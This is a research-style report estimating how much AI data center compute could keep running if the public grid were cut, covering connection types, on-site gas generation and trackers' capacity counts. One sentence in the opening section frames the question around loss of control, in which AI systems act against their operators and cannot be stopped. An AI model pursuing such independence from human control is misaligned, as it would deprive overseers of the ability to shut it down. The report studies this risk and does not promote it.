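# How much frontier AI compute could run with the public grid disconnected

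## What does it mean for an AI data center to run without the grid?

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. The largest sites, the frontier campuses where companies train or serve the leading models, can draw more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, compares that to the power needs of San Diego. Most AI data centers take their electricity from the public grid, the shared network of power plants and lines that utilities and grid operators run. A growing number also have their own power plants, and developers advertise some of these sites as off-grid. How much AI computing could continue with the grid disconnected depends on the equipment at each site and on what "running without the grid" means.

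Developers care about the answer because a private power plant can get a campus working years before a utility could connect it. Grid planners need to know how much load their system may have to serve. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets in the United States, found that PJM, the grid operator for thirteen states and Washington, D.C., did not fully count customers with on-site generation when it planned for adequate supply (*Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing*, 2025). People who study loss of control over AI, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop them, ask how much such systems depend on electricity that others supply and could cut off.

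### The meter and the vocabulary around it

Grid power travels over high-voltage lines to a substation, which lowers the voltage and feeds the campus's switchgear, cables and finally its racks of servers. A meter measures the electricity where the grid's wires meet the campus's. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, distinguishes equipment on the grid's side, which is in front of the meter, from equipment on the campus's side, including batteries and generators, which is behind it. "Behind-the-meter generation" therefore describes where a power plant is, and a campus that uses it may or may not also have a grid connection.

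The industry uses "behind-the-meter", "off-grid", "islanded", "co-located" and "microgrid" almost interchangeably, which frustrates Holbrook and colleagues. They suspect that some developers like "microgrid" because it avoids the word "gas". But the terms have different meanings, and the differences determine what happens to a data center when the grid is disconnected.

Strictly, an off-grid data center has no operating electrical connection to the public grid, but the term is sometimes used more loosely. Troutman's *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a law firm's guide for developers, describes off-grid projects as unconnected but mentions some that have considered a limited grid connection for emergencies. The *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, is much stricter. It would exempt private power systems from federal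 regulation only if they have no grid connection "for primary or backup supply", and they would lose the exemption as soon as they connected.

A site is islanded while it runs on local generation, whether it has disconnected from the grid or has no grid connection. A site is islandable if it has a grid connection but can disconnect and power its own load. "Microgrid" covers both islandable and off-grid sites, since the U.S. Department of Energy's definition requires only a group of loads and power sources with clear boundaries that acts as one unit toward the grid. Under the definition FERC uses, co-located load connects to a power plant on the plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid, so a co-located data center usually has an indirect grid connection through the plant.

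### Four ways to connect

Holbrook and colleagues classify sites by their wiring. A grid-supplied data center runs on the public grid and keeps on-site batteries and generators only as backup for when the grid fails. A grid-parallel data center can draw on a local plant and the grid together. An export-only site runs on its local plant and may send surplus power to the grid, but may not import power to serve the load. An off-grid site has only its local plant.

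Grid-parallel is the broadest of these types. Holbrook and colleagues illustrate its range with three versions of a 1,000 MW data center, which differ in the size of the local plant and in the import limit, the most power the site may take from the grid. The calculations below cover the loss of the grid connection and the loss of the plant, assuming the data center runs at full load without backup power.

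| Local plant | Import limit | If the grid breaker opens | If the whole local plant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 750 MW of load has no supply | The grid can carry everything |
| 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | The plant can carry everything | The grid can carry everything |
| 1,200 MW | 250 MW | The plant can carry everything | 750 MW of load has no supply |

With the 250 MW plant, when the breaker opens, the load is four times what the generators can carry. Unless batteries fill the gap or the campus first sheds 750 MW of computing, the generators slow down, the frequency of the current drops below the 60 hertz that American equipment is designed for, and protective switches disconnect the generators within seconds. At best, the plant can keep a quarter of the data center running.

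The two campuses with 1,200 MW plants have the same generating capacity once disconnected from the grid, but they may not be equally ready for the disconnection. An operator with a 1,000 MW import limit can buy cheap grid power on a mild night and leave the engines off. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that gas engines need about ten minutes to go from a cold start to full output, so batteries would have to power the campus for that long. With a 250 MW limit, the plant must already be supplying at least 750 MW whenever the data center runs at full load, so losing the grid removes at most 250 MW. The campus with the smaller connection is therefore better prepared to lose the grid, but it can import less power if its plant fails.

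Texas's rules provide for this last arrangement. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes a category that the board of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's main grid operator, approved in June 2026. In this category, a campus that builds new generation could run 1,000 MW of load while never drawing more than 100 MW from the grid.

Export-only sites cause the most confusion because the data center is electrically connected to the grid, even though its owner can truthfully say it takes no power from it. The data center's circuit joins the plant's alternating-current system, which joins the grid, and all the generators on an interconnected grid turn in step. When a large power station elsewhere trips, the inertia of every spinning machine on the network resists the change in frequency, which benefits the data center too. In its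 *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), FERC held that co-located loads benefit from regulation and black start even when their net withdrawals are zero. Regulation is the constant small adjustment of generators that keeps frequency steady, and black start is the ability to restart a dead system from units that need no outside power.

If the breaker opens while such a site is exporting, the plant must cut its output at once because the surplus has nowhere to go. It must then hold frequency steady on its own, even though the load can jump by many megawatts in under a second. Some plants can do this, but others, possibly including nuclear plants, may not be able to. In a case before FERC, two utility companies, Exelon and FirstEnergy, argued that a reactor must keep a grid connection as a condition of its license and cannot provide services such as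 regulation, so a data center beside one always depends on the grid. The commission accepted that a reactor might depend on the grid in this way, but said this did not affect the question it was deciding, which was what transmission service the customer should be able to buy. The dependence matters a great deal if the grid is disconnected, because a campus could get all its electricity from the reactor next door and still lose its supply when the grid connection opened.

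A site can also change type over time. Bridge power is on-site generation that runs a data center until its grid connection is ready, after which the same generators often become the backup. Other projects keep the on-site plant as the main supply and add a grid connection later as backup. Holbrook and colleagues have seen designs that expect 99 or 99.9 percent uptime while islanded, and 99.9 or 99.99 percent, respectively, after connecting. In these designs, connecting cuts expected downtime by a factor of ten, for example from about 88 hours a year at 99 percent uptime to about nine at 99.9 percent.

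### Hours or months

How long the site must run without the grid matters as much as how it connects. Short-term independence means carrying the normal AI load for hours or days on stored energy and fuel. Sustained independence means carrying that load for months, with fuel arriving by its usual route. A campus that must switch off three quarters of its chips to keep running meets neither definition, even though it can still do some computing.

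A grid-supplied campus with enough batteries and diesel generators for its whole load, and two days of diesel in its tanks, easily passes the short-term test. On the third day it depends on fuel deliveries, and even with full tanks it would probably fail the sustained test because its generators are meant for standby use. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* explains that engine makers rate their machines by duty under an international standard. A standby rating applies to limited hours of use at a site normally supplied by a utility, while a continuous rating covers full output around the clock. Two sets of engines with the same rated megawatts can therefore differ in whether they could run through a summer. A plant with continuous-duty engines and a gas pipeline is much more likely to pass the sustained test, provided it also has the spare units, parts and crew to keep running during repairs.

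The scale of the outage also matters. A failed transformer, or a breaker opened on purpose, cuts off one campus but leaves power on at the gas compressors, waterworks, telephone networks and fuel depots around it. A regional blackout can cut power to those too. Fuel keeps arriving under the sustained test, so it does not cover this harder case. Winter Storm Uri left 11 million people without power in February 2021. Haynes Strader, an executive at the developer Skybox Datacenters, told Troutman that thermal power plants lost their own electricity supply during the storm, shut down, and could not restart when Texas needed them hours later. This is a developer's account, given while defending the Texas grid's general record, rather than an inquiry's finding. But a gas plant beside a data center could depend on outside electricity in the same way.

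A regional power shortage can affect a grid-connected campus before any blackout occurs. By May 2026 Texas had approved two arrangements in which existing power plants serve data centers directly. Holbrook and colleagues report that under both, within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, the data center must reduce its consumption or switch to backup, and the plant must return its full output to the grid. The campus may therefore lose its supply from the neighboring plant during a grid emergency.

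### From a plant's rating to working chips

Announcements of on-site power often give nameplate capacity, the sum of the rated outputs of all the generating units on a site. Firm output, the power a plant can deliver reliably with some units out of service, is always lower, so no sensible operator plans to use the full nameplate capacity. Some of the power the data center draws also never reaches the computing equipment. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and electrical losses, while IT power is only what the computing equipment uses.

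An example from Pandey and colleagues shows the first gap. A data center that draws 200 MW in total has 26 gas engines of 11 MW each, for a nameplate capacity of 286 MW. Normally 23 engines run at about 80 percent of their rating, and the other three are on standby or under maintenance. If one of the 23 fails, the remaining 22 increase their output slightly. At full power, those 22 could produce 242 MW, which is the plant's firm output with four units unavailable.

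The 200 MW is facility power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that facility power at peak is 1.4 times IT power for most AI data centers, which leaves about 143 MW for computing equipment, half of the plant's 286 MW nameplate capacity. In a separate estimate based on Nvidia's specifications, Epoch AI finds that a facility needs 2.44 watts for each watt its AI processors use, to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and losses. At that ratio, the plant can power about 82 MW of processors.

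The proportions vary from site to site. Epoch AI uses 1.2 instead of 1.4 for efficient operators such as Google and Amazon, which would raise the IT power in this example to 167 MW. Pandey and colleagues report that a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, pairs 2.3 gigawatts of engines with 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, so its nameplate is 1.6 times its IT power, compared with twice in the example. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of a data center's capacity, so a plant slightly too small for the peak might still meet demand on an ordinary day.

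IT power is only a proxy for computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. The common unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, which equals the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI puts that at about two quadrillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, the format it believes most frontier training runs use.

### Why developers avoid the grid

Developers of large AI data centers generally prefer a grid connection because it is more reliable than on-site generation alone, according to RAND's *Assessing the Energy Potential of Artificial Intelligence Data Center Sites* (2026). Pandey and colleagues put the American grid's average availability over ten years at 99.93 percent, or about six hours without power a year. A single private plant needs expensive spare machines to match that.

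The problem with connecting to the grid is the wait. A utility may promise a developer 500 MW for 2027, then move the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say such delays are common and that utilities face little or no penalty for them. In their data, start dates for on-site plants cluster around 2027 and 2028, while grid connection dates slip toward 2030. Pandey and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that data centers in Texas were requesting tens of gigawatts of new connections every month, while little more than one gigawatt had been approved in the previous year. The very largest campuses may not be able to get a near-term grid connection date. RAND estimates that about 4.2 gigawatts is the practical limit for grid-connected power at any one American site by 2030.

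Getting power sooner is worth a lot of money to an AI data center. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a company renting out AI computing takes in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so opening a 200 MW data center six months early brings in $1 billion to $1.2 billion. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues estimated that selling the output of AI models, rather than renting out the machines, could bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, while a power plant to support a gigawatt of IT power costs roughly $5 billion. At that rate, revenue would cover the cost of the plant in under three weeks. SemiAnalysis sells market data to this industry, and the $100 billion is what a gigawatt can earn when demand is strong, so it shouldn't be treated as an average. Even at the older rental rate, though, the plant costs about half a year's revenue, and a two-year delay in connecting to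 the grid would lose about four times that amount.

This reasoning is a much stronger argument for starting without the grid than for staying off it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find that most behind-the-meter sites use on-site power as a bridge while their owners wait for a grid connection, and Epoch AI expects almost every data center that starts on its own power to connect eventually. Pandey and colleagues note, however, that some vendors of on-site power tell customers never to connect and offer to run their whole supply under long contracts.

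## How much AI compute is there, and where is it?

Published estimates of total AI compute differ in what they include. The broadest covers nearly every AI chip in the world. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that running all the AI chips major manufacturers had sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), roughly the peak demand of New York State.

To estimate this total, Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold each quarter, then multiplies each number by the chip's rated power. It multiplies the result by 2.5 to get facility power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so a million of them count as 1.75 GW of facility power. The chips alone account for about 12 GW of the total.

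The 30 GW figure is the power the chips would need if they all ran at full power at once, so actual consumption is lower. It also counts all delivered chips, including some that are still in boxes or unfinished data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the data leave out smaller manufacturers and don't subtract retired chips, though Epoch AI expects neither to matter much. For some manufacturers, the figures for the last quarter of 2025 are extrapolated.

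The bigger problem is that the number is nearly a year old. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists an overview from July 2026 that still puts the draw of AI computing at "tens of gigawatts", so a current figure has to come from other data. One option is to scale up the old number. The computing capacity of all AI chips grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, while the energy efficiency of the hardware improves by about 40 percent a year. At those rates, power capacity would grow about 1.9 times a year and reach roughly 56 GW by the end of 2026.

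Epoch AI's list of large campuses gives a lower estimate. At the end of November 2026 it had 99 sites with 20.4 GW of facility power, and Epoch AI believes they hold about 46 percent of the world's AI compute. If the remaining chips need as much power per unit of computing, the world total is about 44 GW. The total is probably somewhat higher because the listed campuses tend to have newer, more efficient chips, so around 50 GW seems a reasonable guess for now. But the 46 percent has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, and that uncertainty alone would allow a total anywhere from 26 to 68 GW.

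Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. At the current rate, this new supply doubles every nine months. The 2.6 used above is the growth of the whole stock of AI compute.

### Data centers of all kinds

In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 120 GW of capacity across data centers of all types and expects another 120 GW by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. About 80 percent of the existing capacity is in China, the United States and the European Union, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

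Data centers use much less than that on average. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, puts their 2025 consumption at 485 terawatt-hours, an average of 55 GW. Most of the 120 GW is not for AI, so dividing an off-grid AI campus's capacity by it would understate the campus's share of AI capacity.

The IEA also uses satellite images to track 93 purpose-built AI data centers. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that their "inferred potential capacity" reached 17 GW in September 2026, ten times as much as two years earlier, and should reach about 50 GW when the sites are finished. Epoch AI's 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The IEA's 17 GW is between those figures, so the two datasets roughly agree whether the IEA means IT power or facility power.

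The tenfold growth is harder to accept as stated. In April the IEA said the capacity of these sites had more than tripled in 18 months, which is a noticeably slower pace. Building may have sped up over the summer, but the agency may also have added sites or changed what it counts.

### How to measure a campus from the air

Epoch AI's list is the best public source on individual campuses, but its errors carry over into any estimate that uses it. Its method relies on cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. This equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it.

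Epoch AI estimates how much heat the cooling units can remove by counting and measuring the units and their fans, then comparing them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Some of that heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so Epoch divides by a factor that accounts for them to get IT power. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

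Air-quality permits also help where the images don't, because they usually list the backup generators and any gas turbines, and sometimes include blueprints. If Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips at a site, it calculates IT power from those instead, which it considers more reliable. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave facility power of 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

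About 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a campus estimated at 1,000 MW means between 710 and 1,400 MW. Errors can be larger when the researchers misidentify equipment. They once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Adding up 99 sites should cancel many of the individual errors, but it won't correct a cooling model that is wrong in the same direction everywhere.

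Epoch AI's omissions matter at least as much as its measurement errors. When its list began in November 2025, it covered 13 American campuses and about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It now covers 46 percent. Epoch AI mostly skips data centers that opened before 2024 and, in the United States, those that will have less than about 100 MW of IT power when finished. It misses others because they are obscure. Its cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

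On-site power is probably less common in the unlisted half than in the listed half. The campuses with the most reason to build private power plants are very large and new, and Epoch AI is most likely to find those.

### The largest campuses

These were the five largest AI data centers on Epoch AI's list at the end of November 2026. The list of users comes from an earlier Epoch AI table, and the last column is computing capacity divided by IT power.

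| Campus | Chip owner | Known users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
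| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

Colossus 2 ranks first in both power and computing capacity. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon uses its own Trainium processors there. In Epoch AI's sales data, a Trainium2 draws 500 watts and does about two thirds of the work of an H100. That is slightly less work per watt than the H100, which came out in 2022, and much less than Nvidia's newer chips.

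H100-equivalents are based on peak speed, but real workloads also depend on memory and on how fast the chips can exchange data. H100-equivalents still reflect the value of the computing better than power does, though power is the more natural unit for measuring how much load an on-site plant can carry.

The order also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first in early November and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Prometheus was outside the top five in one late-November version of the list and fourth in the next. A jump like that within days may reflect new evidence as much as new machines.

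The ranking of planned campuses depends even more on the unit. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin ranks first by IT power at completion, with 2,263 MW, followed by New Carlisle with 1,925 MW and OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico with 1,750 MW, all by 2028. In Epoch AI's projections of computing capacity for 2030, published by Kiplinger, Stargate New Mexico leads with 5.1 million H100-equivalents, Fairwater Wisconsin is third with 4.5 million, and New Carlisle is not in the top five. The different dates account for some of the change, but sites that install their chips later also get better ones.

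For the same reason, the record for a single site has grown faster in computing than in power, doubling every seven months in H100-equivalents and every ten months in megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A campus that opens in 2028 will therefore account for a larger share of total AI computing than of total AI power.

### Where the chips are, and the gap in China

Most of this hardware is in the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went there and about 10 percent went to China, including chips made in China. Its campus list includes 15 sites in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia.

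The Chinese share is much less certain than the American one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet. ChinaTalk also tried to estimate the total from how much AI people in China use, which requires guessing what share of the country's chips is running at any moment. The plausible range is 10 to 30 percent, and each percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

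Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total AI compute. These chips don't distort estimates of the world total much, since Nvidia recorded them as sold, but the sales data assign them to other countries.

Individual Chinese campuses are even harder to measure. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on existing Chinese systems as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned systems for lack of information. One of the few well-documented sites is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) treats the blur of spinning fans in satellite images as evidence that buildings were operating, along with parked cars outside one of them. It estimates that the campus has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.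 Horinger has about a seventh of Colossus 2's power but only about an eighteenth of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do much less computation per watt.

Much larger Chinese sites may be coming. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia that could eventually draw about a gigawatt, according to people cited by TechNode (2026). At the ratio Epoch AI assumes for the next building at Horinger, 160,000 of those chips would equal only about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

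The uncertainty is tolerable for a world total. If China had twice the computing Epoch AI attributes to it, and all the extra were missing from the sales data, the total would rise by about a tenth. The lack of data on campuses matters more, because working out what share of Chinese AI computing has its own power supply requires knowing where it is.

### What "frontier" can mean

"Frontier AI compute" has no fixed definition. It can mean all AI chips, on the view that any of them could run a leading model or contribute to training one. It can mean only the chips at the largest campuses, such as those Epoch AI and the IEA track. Or it can mean the chips the leading AI companies use, wherever they are.

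Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing available to five leading developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. Together they had about 6.1 million, out of a world total of between 15 and 20 million. The estimates for individual companies are uncertain, particularly for Google DeepMind, which could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million. Google also uses its chips for search, advertising and cloud customers, and doesn't publish how it divides them.

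The companies that use AI compute also don't always own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and the terms for any one campus are often secret. Anthropic is a tenant at Colossus 2, so part of a campus that SpaceXAI built for itself now counts toward a competitor's compute. Under this definition, a new lease can change how much a company depends on the grid even if no equipment moves.

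A single campus with 1 GW of IT power and no grid connection would need 1.2 to 1.4 GW including cooling and losses, which is 2 to 3 percent of a world total of around 50 GW. It would make up about 6 percent of the IT power of the campuses on Epoch AI's list. If OpenAI were the only tenant, it would be more than half the size of the 1.9 GW fleet OpenAI reported for the end of 2025.

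## How much on-site generation is running, being built or only announced?

By late November 2026, American data centers had roughly 3 to 5 GW of their own power plants running. Another 4 to 17 GW was under construction, depending on what counts as construction, and developers had announced around 100 GW or more beyond that. The ranges are wide because the four organizations that track on-site generation count different things.

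Cleanview, a research firm that tracks American data centers and power projects, has published three totals this year. In February, its report *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 data centers with plans for 56 GW of behind-the-meter generation. A new edition in June, by the firm's chief executive, Michael Thomas, raised that to 59 data centers and about 90 GW. The October total was over 115 GW at more than 100 gas plants, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026), which summarizes a magazine article that draws on Cleanview's data.

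BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, counts gas plants at data centers worldwide. Its March figures appear in Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), and its November total appears in EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Global Energy Monitor, which keeps a database of gas plants, published its latest US figures in August in Jenny Martos's report, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double in six months*. Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count equipment orders and, separately, the IT power that on-site plants supply.

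| Organization | Date (2026) | Region | What it counts | Total (GW) | Under construction (GW) | Operating (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview | February | US | On-site generation at 46 data centers | 56 | – | – |
| Cleanview, Thomas | June | US | On-site generation at 59 data centers | About 90 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Cleanview, via Newsroom America | October–November | US | More than 100 gas plants | Over 115 | 15.8 | 4.9 |
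| BloombergNEF, via Bloomberg Law | March | World | 115 planned on-site gas projects | 114 | 7.5 | 2 |
| BloombergNEF, via EconoTimes | November | World | Gas plants proposed alongside data centers | 181 (165 in US) | – | – |
| Global Energy Monitor, Martos | August | US | Gas plants meant to power data centers directly | 189 | 16.9 | Not included |
| SemiAnalysis, Holbrook and colleagues | September | Not specified | Binding equipment orders for AI sites | 75 | – | – |
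| SemiAnalysis, Holbrook and colleagues | End of year | US | IT power supplied by on-site plants | – | – | About 3 |

### How the organizations count

Thomas and his staff at Cleanview read hundreds of permits, securities filings, utility filings and press releases to try to determine what equipment each developer was actually installing. Air permits help because they often list turbine models and capacities. The firm then checked each site's progress in high-resolution satellite images.

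BloombergNEF also uses permits, along with news reports and company announcements. Global Energy Monitor tracks all gas plants in development in the United States, which totaled 378 GW in August. It classes half of that capacity as intended to power data centers directly. Holbrook and colleagues count only binding orders placed with manufacturers for behind-the-meter power at AI data centers, and they match the orders to projects. About 20 GW of the 75 GW they count was ordered in the second quarter of 2026.

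Differences in geographic coverage explain only a little of the disagreement. The US portion of BloombergNEF's November total is 165 GW, still far above Cleanview's October figure. The gap between Cleanview and Global Energy Monitor is even larger, though both cover the United States. In August, when Global Energy Monitor had 189 GW, Cleanview had 97 GW at around 60 data centers, according to AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). Texas accounts for a good part of that gap, with 77 GW in Global Energy Monitor's count and somewhat more than 40 GW in Cleanview's.

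The rest probably depends on which early proposals each organization counts, and at what size. Holbrook and colleagues describe a Texas campus, Nexus Hubbard, whose developer has ordered about 750 MW of engines and contracted for about enough gas to run them. The campus's pending air permit covers 5,230 MW. A count based on orders would include less than 1 GW for this site, while one based on permit applications could include more than 5 GW. Holbrook and colleagues don't know whether the developer will sign more gas contracts or asked for a large permit as a hedge.

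Orders and permits also give different national totals. In June, Thomas could identify the manufacturer of about 27 GW of permitted or installed equipment. SemiAnalysis's figure three months later was almost three times that. Some developers order machines before they have a permit, and SemiAnalysis follows suppliers' order books, so it can see purchases that don't yet appear in public records. An order is stronger evidence than a press release because the buyer has committed money, but it doesn't guarantee that the campus will be built.

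"Under construction" is the least consistent category. Thomas's June edition puts 1.1 GW at six projects in this category in its breakdown by stage, but about 7.8 GW in its forecast for 2027. The forecast applies the term to the whole data center project, whether or not work on the power plant has started. It therefore includes the 2.58 GW plant planned for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus in Texas, where five buildings were going up but satellite images showed no generating equipment.

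BloombergNEF's 7.5 GW in March was close to that larger figure. Global Energy Monitor's 16.9 GW in August was far above both, but close to the 15.8 GW attributed to Cleanview in November. Although the last two figures are close, both could include large plants where construction has only just started.

### Did operating capacity more than double after June?

Cleanview's figure for on-site generation in operation rose from 2.0 GW in June to 4.9 GW in November, and its figure for generation under construction rose from 1.1 GW to 15.8 GW. Some of the increase comes from new plants, but a change in what the figures cover probably explains much of it, especially for construction.

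On October 21, Cleanview launched a live tracker that gives the status of every generating unit. The company said operating capacity had nearly doubled since its June report and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Based on the June figures, that would mean just under 4 GW operating and about 4.4 GW under construction. Operating capacity could have reached 4.9 GW a month later if a large plant started up, but capacity under construction would have had to more than triple in five weeks.

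The November figures imply a June baseline of about 2.5 GW operating and 4 GW under construction, both higher than what Cleanview published in June. The firm may have restated its June figures under the new tracker's rules, or the November figures may use a different definition from the October announcement.

Cleanview's home page lists capacity for the five largest equipment makers, which adds up to 2.7 GW operating and 4.3 GW under construction, or 7 GW in all. The November figures add up to 20.7 GW. The fifth-largest maker, Siemens Energy, has 732 MW across the two stages, so filling the gap would take at least 19 more makers, even if each were almost as large. More likely, the November figures include each plant at its full planned size once work begins, or they include many units whose maker Cleanview hasn't identified.

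There is good evidence of some new plant, though. All of the 1,990 MW that Thomas counted as operating in June came from turbines. The home page now shows about 600 MW of running piston engines, from Jenbacher and Caterpillar. It also shows about 2.1 GW from the three turbine makers in the top five, slightly more than June's total. The engines and the added turbine capacity account for 0.7 GW of the 2.9 GW rise. Cleanview also said in October that a project with almost no media coverage had recently started up and was one of the largest in operation.

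Growth at SpaceXAI's Colossus campuses, which had three quarters of the operating capacity in June, is harder to interpret. In November, Cleanview's *New Look, New Tools* put Colossus 2 at 1.8 GW of active power and Colossus 1 at 300 MW, which together is 600 MW more than the 1.5 GW of turbines Thomas counted at the two sites in June. But the November figures describe the data centers rather than their turbines, and Holbrook and colleagues report that Colossus 1 has moved from on-site power to the grid. The 600 MW difference therefore doesn't show how much turbine capacity the company added.

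SemiAnalysis's estimate makes the higher operating figure more believable. At the Shackelford County campus's ratio of 1.6 MW of nameplate capacity per megawatt of IT power, 3 GW of IT power corresponds to 4.8 GW of generation. But Holbrook and colleagues write in one place that on-site plants will supply 3 GW by the end of 2026, and in another that the plants already did in September.

Cleanview's 4.9 GW is therefore plausible as a total for late 2026, but it can't be compared directly with the 2.0 GW from June to get a growth rate. The manufacturer data support a lower figure of around 3 GW once smaller makers are included.

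### From announcement to construction

Thomas's June breakdown is the clearest public record of how few announced plants anyone had built. It uses the narrow definition of construction.

| Stage, June 2026 | Projects | Capacity (MW) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 | 60.0% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 | 36.6% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 | 2.2% |

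For every megawatt running or under construction, another 28 MW had only been announced or permitted, and a permit alone shows little about whether anyone will build the plant. Texas had by far the most announced capacity, but two thirds of the capacity under construction was in New Albany, Ohio, at projects for Meta and the developer EdgeConneX.

The other counts show a smaller but still large gap. In Global Energy Monitor's data, 9 percent of the capacity in development was under construction in August. The share in BloombergNEF's March count was 7 percent. Even in Cleanview's November figures, which show the smallest gap, less than a fifth of the total was under construction or operating.

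These low shares don't prove that most of the projects will fail. Developers announced 92 percent of the capacity in Thomas's count after the start of 2025, so most of the projects were less than 18 months old in June, and few would have been finished by then even if all of them were serious. Cleanview wrote in February that it began its research skeptical of many projects but found crews already working through the night at some of them.

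### Duplicate and speculative projects

Developers often pursue several projects while intending to build only one, which Cleanview calls the "phantom project" phenomenon. A developer with one likely customer for a gigawatt of capacity might secure land and apply for permits in three states, then build wherever power arrives first. A tracker that lists all three sites would show 3 GW of planned generation when the developer expects to build only 1 GW.

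Cleanview tries to deal with this by looking for equipment purchases. In February it found specific deals with manufacturers at about two thirds of the projects it tracked. These deals are useful evidence, but buyers can speculate in turbines too. Holbrook and colleagues report that some buyers without a data center site have paid deposits or signed minimum purchase agreements, mostly for gas turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy. Because new turbines are scarce, these buyers can sell their place in the queue. In one resale, the price of a delivery slot was 16 percent above the original fixed price, or 46 percent with all costs included.

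Turbines from failed projects also enter this secondary market. Trackers could count a turbine twice if another developer buys it before they remove the failed project from their lists.

Many of the largest projects have no customer, which makes them hard to finance. Few developers can pay for a gigawatt-scale plant themselves, and lenders want a long-term contract with a tenant before they will fund one. Tenants want a credible delivery date, which a developer can't offer without first paying deposits on equipment.

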